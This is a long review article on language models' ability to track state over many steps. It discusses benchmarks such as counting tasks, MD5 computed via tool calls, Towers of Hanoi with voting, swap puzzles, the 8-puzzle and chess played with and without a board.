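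Dai and Fan conclude that models count with a limited set of internal states rather than a general rule. But identical symbols also give attention no way to tell the 300th item from the 301st, whereas different words help mark positions in a list. A model could therefore fail this test at a low count and still keep a running total over a long list in the dictionary task.

### One model, three horizons

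The benchmark by Chapra and colleagues shows how much the horizon depends on the kind of state. In the grid task, the model rotates a 3 × 3 grid of numbers, swaps its corners and shifts its rows. In the variables task, it moves digits among seven variables and does arithmetic on them. In the alliance task, it updates the relations among ten agents as new alliances and rivalries form.

On the grid, the three strongest models had fitted step accuracies of 0.92 to 0.93. With *p* = 0.92, the horizon is

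ln(0.5) / ln(0.92) = 0.693 / 0.0834 ≈ 8.3 steps.

The fitted values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply horizons of about 53 steps on the variables, 9 on the grid and 5 on the alliances, so the longest is about 11 times the shortest. A claim that a model "can track 50 steps" therefore means little without a description of the steps.

Final answers are also more misleading on some tasks than on others. A faulty trace preceded 8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers on the variables task and 56% on the alliances task, compared with 14.5% across the whole benchmark.

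The finding that writing out the state doesn't help rests on a very small experiment. Chapra and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20 alliance problems of 15 steps, with and without an instruction to restate every relation after each step. It solved none in either condition. Because the model scored zero without the instruction, the test could not have shown that the instruction makes performance worse. It could also have missed a benefit, since a model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 problems about one time in twenty. When the team instead gave each agent a numbered slot, the model solved 4 of 20.

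Other evidence suggests that writing the state can help a great deal. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) used stories in which the model had to track what different people believed about objects. Models were 87% accurate when they wrote out every intermediate state, but 44% accurate when they narrated the story at roughly similar length. Accuracy fell as models wrote the state less often, until they did no better than with no reasoning at all. The findings probably differ because writing the state helps when a model can usually do the update, and does little when it can't, as in the alliance task.

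### Copying four numbers through 196 calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, by Pai and Xian (2026) of the company LeanMCP, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint called a digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit words, which are numbers of up to ten digits, and changes them over 64 rounds. One wrong digit at any point will almost certainly make the digest wrong. The model could not have memorised the answers because the inputs were unfamiliar strings.

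In the main experiment, the model used exact software tools for the arithmetic, calling them three times per round, plus twice to set up and twice to finish, for a total of 196 calls. After each round it had to put the new word in the right place, move the other words along and pass the right ones to the next tool. After the first few rounds, the four words are the four latest results of the mixing tool, so the task is mostly to copy long numbers from the context in the right order. If the model copies one wrongly, the tools compute from the wrong number and the error spreads.

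On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced none because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because the experimenters aborted the run during development. Counting all 105 runs, the success rate was 20%. The 62% is too high because it leaves out real failures to finish, and the 20% is too low because it includes aborted runs. If every call were equally likely to fail, these rates would correspond to accuracies of about 99.8% and 99.2% per call. Pai and Xian describe the counts as provisional. On a second provider's servers, the same model produced only two digests in 73 runs, and both were wrong.

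The most common first mistake was putting the words in the wrong places after a round. Seven long runs skipped from round 39 to round 48, and none of the successful runs did. Rounds 40 to 47 are the second half of one of MD5's four 16-round stages, so the model may have lost its place in the procedure at a point where the steps look alike. Random copying errors would not keep happening at the same round.

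When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context between calls, success fell sharply, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the identical text from the model's reasoning channel to its visible messages did not restore performance. This suggests that the model relied on finding its reasoning where it had been trained to expect it, though Pai and Xian give no success counts for the comparison. Deleting old reasoning did no apparent harm in the dictionary test, but there the user dictated each turn and the latest total stayed in view, whereas the MD5 model had to keep track of its own place in a long procedure.

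In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and returned the majority answer. The two copies could still compute correct digests. When runs failed, it was usually because the first copy mishandled the four words. Correcting all the arithmetic did not fix runs with that error.

### A million moves, one at a time

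*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system in which a model never has to do more than one step at a time. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them without an error using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training.

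Each move began with a fresh call to the model. The prompt contained a strategy that determines every move, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. A program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong, and counted the rest as votes. It kept calling the model until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call.

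The strength of this rule comes from the required lead. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability *p* and that all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. A contest that the correct answer wins has three more correct votes than wrong ones. Exchanging correct and wrong votes turns it into a contest of the same length that the wrong answer wins. The first is (*p* / (1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second, whatever its length, so the chance that the correct answer wins is

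*p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

With *p* = 0.999, about the accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues measured, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion contests, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand errors. With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three would give an error-free solution only about a third of the time, but a lead of four would do so about 99% of the time. A small increase in the required lead can therefore make error-free solutions likely on far longer tasks.

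MAKER shows that a model can perform single steps very reliably when a program keeps the record. It doesn't show that a model can track a state over a million steps, because the model never has to remember anything between calls or find the current position among a million old ones. The model computes each new position, but the program stores it, and voting removes most errors before they reach a later call. This setup is close to a practical version of the inductive scratchpad, with an error filter added.

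The calculation also assumes that the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. If *p* is 0.4, the correct answer gets three votes ahead first only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that percentage further. Steps where the correct answer is not the most likely one seem to be rare in Towers of Hanoi. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, gpt-4.1-mini got no step wrong both times. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on a version of the puzzle declined as it would if small random errors accumulated.

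Pushkin and Abbé (2026) describe a puzzle in *LEAD* where the assumption fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of *n* pieces swap places along a line by slides and jumps, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the full strategy. The models made almost no errors on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few, and these hard steps differed between models. With one-step calls and voting, GPT-5.2 solved every run with 14 pieces a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. The longest of these puzzles takes 288 moves, so length does not explain the failure at 15.

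They addressed this by having the model work out eight moves ahead whenever votes on a step disagreed, starting from both the current position and the previous one. The program then held a vote on what these longer runs had chosen for the disputed step. With this change, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run at all three sizes. Looking a few moves ahead can show the model that a move leads nowhere sensible, which it would miss if asked for that move alone.

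Pushkin and Abbé also found that if GPT-5.2 got the first move of an eight-move run right, it tended to stay accurate for the rest. This looks like the reverse of self-conditioning, with correct earlier steps making later ones more reliable. Some of the effect may arise because easy steps come in groups. But at larger problem sizes, GPT-5.2 also did better with many moves per call than with one, so starting afresh at each call, which helps a weaker model, may deprive a stronger one of useful context.

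### Who keeps the state

The step accuracies below assume a constant error rate. Adding a number, changing a set of variables and copying a ten-digit word are different tasks, so the accuracies are not a ranking of the models.

| Test | Where the state is between steps | Result | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, one word per turn | In the model's last answer | Qwen3-32B, no thinking: below 50% within 15 turns | Below 95.5% |
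| Sinha and colleagues, all words at once | In the model's own trace | GPT-5: at least 80% at 2,176 additions | 99.99% |
| Chapra and colleagues, variables | In the model's own trace | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 55% at 50 steps | 98.7% |
| Pai and Xian | In tool results that the model copies | gpt-oss-120b: 62% of completed runs, 20% of all, at 196 calls | 99.8% or 99.2% |
| Meyerson and colleagues | In a program outside the model | gpt-4.1-mini: 1,048,575 moves without error | About 99.9% before voting |

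The tests relevant to long chains of thought are those in which the model has to read and extend its own trace. GPT-5's result is the best of these, but the steps in its task can be done in any order. The steps in the MD5 task must be done in order, but exact tools supply each new value. None of the four studies has a reasoning model carry out thousands of order-dependent updates unaided while a checker scores every written state.

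No one appears to have published a rerun of the dictionary test on the leading models of late 2026, either. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its 2,176 additions probably understate what the best current models can do. The newest evidence comes from StateBench, a set of tests that Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. StateBench has four levels. At the first, a variable never changes once it has a value. At the second, a new value can overwrite the old one, as in a recount of a storeroom. The third allows updates that depend on the variable's own value, such as adding 7 to it. At the fourth, which includes problems like the five-cup one, variables can take one another's values. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that the tests at this level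 involve swapping and resetting between 2 and 16 variables.

Frontier models' accuracy on StateBench falls sharply with length from the third level onwards, according to the summary in *Evaluating Physically Grounded Procedural Reasoning in VLMs through Real-World Execution* (2026). This fits the earlier contrast between recounting a storeroom, which erases past mistakes, and swapping cups, which carries them forward.

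## Puzzles in which the model must choose the steps

A model that has to find its own moves can fail at planning as well as execution, or give up early. Puzzles are convenient for studying these failures because a program can check every move and the experimenter can make the puzzle longer without changing its rules.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. It used Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, both described above, and two other puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack. The team mainly compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet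 with thinking turned on, to their non-thinking counterparts. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their scores fell to zero they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When they failed, they often settled on a wrong answer early and spent the rest of the trace on it. Shojaee and colleagues also report that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. Since the algorithm supplies the plan, a model that still fails must be making mistakes in execution or not attempting to execute the whole thing.

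In Towers of Hanoi, the collapse can look sudden on a graph of accuracy against number of disks even if the model is equally good at every move. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so at a constant error rate it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve 73% of puzzles with 6 disks (63 moves), 28% with 8 disks (255 moves) and fewer than 1% with 10 disks (1,023 moves). However, a constant error rate does not explain why the models wrote less on the larger puzzles.

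The most prominent reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the collapse was mostly a product of the experiment's design. One of its objections is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Shojaee and colleagues used that boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. A model that recognised that a puzzle was impossible would have scored zero, so the results for six or more pairs don't measure ability.

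The objection about output limits holds only for very large puzzles. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Most models collapsed before 9 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step, which put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to the observed collapse. After commenters pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit.

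Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That would explain why the models wrote less on larger puzzles. It also fits what Panda and colleagues found when they tested arithmetic procedures, where models often failed by answering before the last step. But a few such remarks don't show how many of the failures had this cause.

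Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they could track the disks through 32,767 moves, because the computer running the program does that.

The best evidence that the models failed at execution came later, from MAKER, in which a small model made over a million correct moves when its prompt included the strategy and a program stored the position. The evidence from Checkers Jumping is less clear, because Pushkin and Abbé found a few steps that models usually got wrong even with the same kind of help. In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the scoring program accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is far harder to find, so the models may have spent their effort on a requirement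 that didn't affect their scores.

### Sorting a row by swapping neighbours

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) proposed a general explanation for failures like these, which is that the attention mechanism in transformers cannot track an exact state for more than about 20 to 30 steps. They presented the paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Their August 2026 revision withdraws or weakens much of the argument but gives a fuller account of the data.

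The paper's main puzzle is similar to the cups example. The model gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 numbers and has to turn it into a target row by swapping neighbours. For example, 3 1 4 2 5 becomes 1 2 3 4 5 in three swaps, by way of 1 3 4 2 5 and 1 3 2 4 5. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which equals the number of pairs of numbers in the wrong order. Planning is easy because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the row one step closer to the target, so a model that follows this rule never needs to backtrack.

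The prompt asked for the complete row after every swap. The scoring program took only the swaps, applied them to the starting row and compared the result with the target. GPT-4o, an ordinary model without reasoning training, scored as follows:

| Fewest swaps needed | Unaided (%) | Told the fewest swaps (%) | With a solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| 11–20 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 93.8 |
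| 21–30 | 43.0 | 51.4 | 92.1 |
| 31–40 | 25.8 | 30.4 | 89.4 |
| 41–50 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 86.7 |
| More than 50 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 82.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to one half at a depth of about 22. Guo and colleagues call this depth the model's deterministic horizon. Among the 12 models, the horizons ranged from 19 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 31 for o3-mini, with DeepSeek-R1 at 29 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 27. Guo and colleagues report similar horizons, between 19 and 30, on tasks adapted from software repair, web navigation and database queries, though what counts as a single step is less obvious in those tasks.

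The large gap in the comparison with tools does not reveal whether planning or state tracking was the difficulty, because the solver does both. It returns the finished list of swaps, so the model only has to pass on the puzzle and copy out the answer. A tool that only updated the row after each swap would have been a better test.

The middle column suggests that some of the failures had little to do with tracking. Telling GPT-4o how many swaps were needed raised its accuracy from 28% to 34% on puzzles deeper than 20, even though that count gives no information about the current order of the row. The model probably gained by making fewer unnecessary swaps or by not stopping too soon. Guo and colleagues classified 2,847 failed traces from all their tasks and found that in 21% the model declared success before it reached the target. Misplaced elements accounted for 35% and wrongly applied operations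 for 27%. In most of the rest, the model was stuck in a loop.

### Comparing the written states with the true ones

Guo and colleagues also measured drift directly, with a number they call the State-Space Jaccard. At each step, a checker collects the set *T* of true states so far, which it gets by applying the model's own moves to the true state, and the set *M* of states that the model has written. The measure is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in either:

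|*T* ∩ *M*| / |*T* ∪ *M*|.

The score is 1 if every written state is right and approaches 0 as the written states and the true states overlap less. Precision is the share of written states that are true, and recall is the share of true states that the model wrote.

In the five-cup example from the first section, suppose the model names all five swaps correctly but leaves the row unchanged at the third. The true states, including the starting order, are ABCDE, BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, ACBED and ADBEC. The model writes ABCDE, BACDE, BCADE (twice), ACBDE and AEBDC. The true set has six different orders and the model's has five. They share three of the eight orders that appear in either set, so the measure is 3/8. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/6.

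In the experiments, all three numbers fell steeply:

| Depth | State-Space Jaccard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In the first version of the paper, Guo and colleagues used these figures to judge whether models were unable to track states or could track them but preferred short answers. They reasoned that a preference for short answers would make models leave states out, lowering recall but keeping precision high, while inability would lower both. Both fell, which they took as evidence of inability. In the revision, they note that precision is higher than recall at every depth, the pattern they had attributed to a preference for short answers, and accept that the measure cannot separate the two explanations. In the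 cups example, precision is higher only because the model wrote one order twice.

The measure is still a useful record of drift, but the fall in recall across the table doesn't show how a typical trace develops. Both sets can only grow as a trace gets longer, so the number of states they share can't fall. Yet a recall of 0.59 at depth 20 means about 12 shared states, and a recall of 0.07 at depth 50 means fewer than 4. The later rows must therefore come largely from different puzzles, on which the models went wrong sooner.

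### An error rate that rises with depth

To explain the fall in accuracy, Guo and colleagues assume that the chance of an error grows steadily along the trace. At step *d* it is

*e*(*d*) = *e*₀ + *g* · *d* / *L*,

where *e*₀ is the error rate at the start, *g* is the rate at which attention weakens, and *L* is the number of steps over which attention can still pick out earlier states. The chance of making no error in *d* steps is then at most the exponential of minus the sum of these error rates. The sum is close to *e*₀*d* + *g d*² / (2*L*), so the depth at which accuracy falls to one half satisfies

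*e*₀*d* + *g d*² / (2*L*) = ln 2,

which gives

*d* = (−*e*₀*L* + √(*e*₀²*L*² + 2*gL* ln 2)) / *g*.

For GPT-4o, they use *e*₀ = 0.02, *g* = 0.15 and *L* = 150. Then *e*₀*L* is 3, the square root is √(9 + 31.19) ≈ 6.34, and *d* is 3.34 / 0.15, or about 22.3 steps. By then, the error rate has risen from 2% to a little over 4%. If it had stayed at 2%, the horizon would have been about 35 steps.

The formula fits well. It gives 78% at depth 10, 35% at depth 30 and 11% at depth 50, compared with 78%, 34% and less than 10% in the conference slides by Guo and colleagues. However, the data determine only the ratio *g*/*L*, about 0.001 per step. According to the revision, the separate values of 0.15 for *g* and 150 for *L* are assumptions, so the experiment did not measure a 150-step limit on attention.

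It isn't clear that the error rate rises at all. The fitted curve puts the 80% horizon at about 9 steps, or 0.41 of the 50% horizon. A constant error rate would give a ratio of 0.322. As the first section explained, the higher ratio is evidence of a rising rate only if each step is no harder in longer puzzles, and here each step probably is harder. Guo and colleagues used short rows for shallow puzzles and long rows for deep ones, since a row of 8 numbers never needs more than 28 swaps. The model has to write out the whole row each time, so deeper puzzles require more writing per step.

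A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model gets each number it writes wrong 0.3% of the time, no matter how long the trace is, and that the puzzles at depths 10, 30 and 50 have rows of 8, 12 and 16 numbers. The model then has to write 80, 360 and 800 numbers, and its chances of getting them all right are

0.997^80 ≈ 79%, 0.997^360 ≈ 34% and 0.997^800 ≈ 9%.

These figures, which assume a constant error rate, almost exactly match the observed ones. The pairing of depths and row lengths is only a plausible guess, so the match doesn't prove that the rate was constant, but it does show that this puzzle alone can't establish that the rate was rising.

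The revision acknowledges that depth and row length vary together, and uses two other tasks as controls. In one, the model tracks the state of a simple machine with 4 to 16 states through a given sequence of inputs. In the other, it evaluates a logic circuit of fixed width. GPT-4o's horizons were 21 and 23 steps, similar to before. These controls show that the horizon can be short even when the state doesn't grow, but they don't show that errors become more frequent along the way. They are also evidence against copying as a complete explanation, because the machine's state is a single label, and an error rate of 0.3% per label would give a horizon of about 230 steps. The model also didn't have to choose its moves in the machine task, so the choice of moves can't be what kept the horizon near 20 there.

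In another measurement relevant to self-conditioning, Guo and colleagues found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. They measured this within single traces, which the dictionary experiments of Sinha and colleagues did not do for reasoning models. But they did not insert the errors deliberately, so the difference may be due as much to the puzzles as to the earlier mistakes. On harder puzzles, a wrong step is more likely both to occur and to follow another wrong step.

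### The claim of an architectural ceiling

Guo and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that no amount of training could overcome the horizon, because attention can carry only a limited amount of information from earlier text at each step. They calculated the limit from the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that look up earlier text in parallel), the size of each head and the length of the context. But their revised calculation for a model like GPT-4o, based on outside estimates of its design, gives a limit of about 18,000 bits per step, while following a row of 16 numbers requires only about 44. They accept in the revision that total capacity is not what holds the models back, so the theorem doesn't predict a failure at 22 steps or at any other depth in these puzzles.

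The theorems on written steps are also evidence against a general ceiling, because they show that a transformer with suitable weights can track a small state for as long as it keeps writing. Training may never produce such weights, but in that case the obstacle is what the model has learned.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from the fine-tuning experiment. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 shortest solutions with every intermediate row written out. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles of depth 10 or less, but by only 0.9 points on those deeper than 20. When trained only on puzzles of depth 30 to 40, the model's accuracy was still no higher than 15% on puzzles deeper than 40.

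In the first version, Guo and colleagues reported a gain of 3.2 points and said the rival explanation predicted a gain of more than 30. The revision replaces that figure with a 5-point threshold that they chose themselves. The first version's main table also listed fine-tuned scores for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, although the text described fine-tuning only Llama. In the revision, only Llama has a fine-tuned score.

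Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a small gain for one small model after 5,000 examples doesn't show the most that fine-tuning could achieve. Amos and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning a far smaller model to track variables in a chain of thought, provided the training sequences were long enough.

The tests with supplied steps support the same conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 has a horizon of 29 swaps here, but it managed over 100 additions in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, and GPT-5 managed over 2,000. Adding numbers may be easier than rearranging a row. If that explains the gap, the horizon depends on the task as much as on the architecture.

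The format may matter too. The model writes out the whole row after each swap, so 50 swaps in a row of 16 take 800 numbers, of which only 100 have moved. Writing only the two numbers that change would shorten the text but, as with the deck of cards, make the current state harder to retrieve. Guo and colleagues did not compare the two formats. An experiment would separate most of these possibilities if it kept the row at 16 numbers, varied the number of swaps, and either dictated the swaps or let the model choose them.

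Two other arguments for the ceiling are also weak. The first is that larger models had longer horizons, in line with a formula based on the number and size of attention heads. But all four models used for this test have heads of the same size, and those with more heads also have more parameters. According to the revision, overall size explains the results equally well. The second is that different models tended to fail on the same puzzles, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, or 0.73 after adjusting for depth. This would be expected if some puzzles are harder for every model, for instance because their rows are longer.

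The experiments don't support the conference slides' claim that long reasoning causes the failures and "does not cure" them. Depth is a property of the puzzle, so low accuracy on deep puzzles doesn't mean that a model would have done better by reasoning less. When the prompt encouraged longer reasoning, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points, too little to count as a real effect. Models trained to reason at length did better than the others. On puzzles deeper than 20, o3-mini scored 42% and GPT-4o scored 28%.

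None of this invalidates the measured horizons for the models and formats tested. *SokoBench* found that reasoning models struggle at similar lengths on simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Its designers suspect that the models make errors they cannot recover from. However, the newest models in Guo and colleagues' study date from late 2025, and the study ran o3 and o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, so current models may have considerably longer horizons.

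### Eight tiles and a list of legal moves

A simple rule always finds a good move in the row puzzle, but no rule that simple works for the 8-puzzle. Eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a 3 × 3 grid, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Good solutions often move a tile away from its final position to let another through. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, all within 31 moves of the solution.

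Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 random positions to four models, which could not run code. GPT-5 with thinking did best, solving 8% when it received only the rules, 22% when the prompt included worked examples, and 30% when the examples demonstrated a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle across all its first attempts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. These two models failed mostly by making illegal moves, which suggests they had lost track of the board.

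GPT-5's failures are harder to explain. A solution takes about 20 moves, and a model that can add up 2,000 numbers could probably carry out 20 slides if it were told which ones to make. But to find a solution, it has to try many sequences of moves and remember which position belongs to each, so it may have to track far more states than the final answer contains.

Schepanowski and Ling then gave each model up to three more attempts at the puzzles it had failed, each starting from the last legal position of the previous attempt. GPT-5 reached a 68% success rate when it was given the search examples, an explanation of its last error and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

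Part of the improvement may have come from correcting the model's state, since each restart replaced its version of the board with the true one. Gemini's success rate rose to 18% when it received the true position and no other feedback, and more informative feedback never raised it further. But each restart also gave the model another attempt, which could succeed by chance, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

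In the last experiment, a program kept track of the board. At each turn, the model received the current position, a list of all legal moves and its own previous move, and chose one move for the program to make. This made illegal moves and drift impossible, but none of the four models solved any puzzles. GPT-5 returned to an earlier position in every run, and Gemini did so in 92% of its runs. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided loops but made little progress before reaching the 50-move limit. On average, its 47 moves reduced the tiles' total distance from their places by only about six squares.

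Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are poor planners even when state tracking is not a problem, but their result doesn't quite show that. GPT-5 had solved 30% of the puzzles when it could plan the whole solution in one response, so the new arrangement made it worse. It now chose a single move in each call and no plan carried over, so it had to work out a route again every time. If it chooses different routes in two calls, the second may undo the progress made in the first. The prompt instructed the models not to repeat moves, but they saw only the latest move, so they could not tell when they were about to return to an older position.

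MAKER also asked for one move at a time, but its prompt contained the whole strategy, so the model lost nothing by starting afresh. In the 8-puzzle, the model has to carry its plan from one move to the next, so it needs a record of where it has been and what it was trying to do, as well as an accurate board. In a long chain of thought, the trace provides that record. A fairer test would leave the trace intact and have a program correct the board after each move.

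### Long problems made of manageable steps

Puzzles with a few simple rules may be a poor guide to longer and more varied reasoning. *LongCoT*, a benchmark from April 2026, has 2,500 expert-designed problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short statement and an answer that a program can check, but solving it requires a network of interdependent steps that takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens to work through. The problems are built from steps that leading models can manage individually. At release, GPT-5.2 had the best score, 9.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 6.1%. Both models date from late 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

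The designers attribute the failures to limits in long reasoning, because each step is manageable alone. But a model can still make occasional mistakes on manageable steps, and these could produce a low score even if its ability doesn't decline as the trace gets longer. If a problem had 100 steps and one mistake spoiled the answer, a model that got 97.7% of the steps right would solve about 9.8% of the problems. With 500 steps, it would need to get 99.5% of them right for the same score.

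One could tell these apart by giving the model each step of a problem separately, with the correct earlier results supplied, and multiplying its accuracies on the steps. If the model solves the whole problem about as often as this product predicts, ordinary errors are enough to explain its failures. If it does worse, the long version introduces another kind of failure, such as drift, self-conditioning, a poor choice of what to work on next, or stopping early. A model that catches its own mistakes could do better than the product predicts.

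## Chess games and chess puzzles

Researchers can use any chess program to check whether a released model is tracking the board correctly. Unlike most of the puzzles above, chess games are common on the internet, so models have seen many of them in training.

A prompt can describe a game in two ways. A move list, usually in a format called PGN, gives the moves from the start:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6`

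A position in the FEN format gives the board as it now stands:

`r1bqkbnr/1ppp1ppp/p1n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 0 4`

Both lines describe the same moment. FEN lists the rows from Black's side of the board to White's, with capital letters for White's pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. It then adds whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters.

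A model that receives only the move list has to carry out all six moves to find out where the pieces are, so an illegal move may mean that it has lost track of the position. If the model receives the FEN line, it already has the position, and an illegal move may mean that it misread the line, misapplied a rule or got confused in its own analysis. A legal but weak move made from a FEN line is little evidence of whether the model can follow a game. Some tests also supply a list of the legal moves, so the model doesn't need to apply the rules.

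### Playing with and without the board

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, ran over 800 games with 13 models. They also took 1,000 positions from such games and asked models for a single move in each. In one condition the model received the position in FEN. In another, called Blindfold, it received only the moves, as a conversation that averaged 47 turns. The positions were the same in both, and these are the results without a list of legal moves:

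| Model | Legal moves, board given (%) | Legal moves, move list only (%) | Top-three moves, board given (%) | Top-three moves, move list only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 86.9 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 21.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (not a reasoning model) | 71.6 | 72.7 | 29.3 | 20.2 |
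| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking off) | 68.4 | 77.3 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

A top-three move is one that Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, ranks among the three best.

All four reasoning models made many more illegal moves without the board. Liu and colleagues read the responses of DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao and found that the models tried to rebuild the position but struggled, especially after more than 90 turns. The reasoning models' illegal moves also tended to come in longer conversations than their legal ones, which is consistent with errors building up as a model replays the game. But the models could write at most 16,384 tokens, and rebuilding a board uses many of them, so some of the drop in performance may come from answers that reached the limit.

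GPT-4.1's results show why legality alone is a poor measure of tracking. The model made legal moves just as often without the board, but Liu and colleagues found that it mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, as if guessing. A likely continuation of a chess game is often legal, even if the model has not tracked where most of the pieces are. DeepSeek-R1 tried to work out the position and scored much lower on legality. GPT-4.1's moves were weaker without the board, so move quality gives some evidence of poor tracking that legality does not.

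Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves were about as good in both conditions, and Liu and colleagues thought it seemed to reconstruct the board without writing much. This is plausible, because models can learn to track the board internally. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes earlier work on small models trained only on move lists, in which researchers used a linear classifier to read the locations of the pieces from the model's internal activity.

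Adding a list of legal moves brought every model in the table to at least 94% legal moves in the Blindfold condition, but it did not fully make up for the missing board. With the list, o3 chose a top-three move 47% of the time in Blindfold and 59% when it also had the board, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 30% and 38% of the time. These gaps remained even though the list reveals part of the position by showing which squares some of the pieces can move from.

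### Illegal moves with the board in view

Models used to make many illegal moves even when given the position in writing. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 puzzles presented this way. GPT-4o answered 12.7% of them with an illegal move, and Claude 3 Opus 46.4%.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of February 2026 against one another at chess, with 40 games for each pair. On every turn, the model received the current position in FEN notation and all the moves played so far, but no list of legal moves. After an invalid answer, the program told the model only that the move was invalid, and the model had up to three more attempts before it lost the game. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku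 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten.

The retry rule strongly affects how much illegal moves change results. Suppose a model plays 40 turns per game and makes an illegal move 0.5% of the time, which comes to 0.2 retries per game. If one illegal move lost the game, the model would lose about 18% of its games this way. With three retries per turn and independent attempts, it would lose only after four illegal moves in a row, which would almost never happen.

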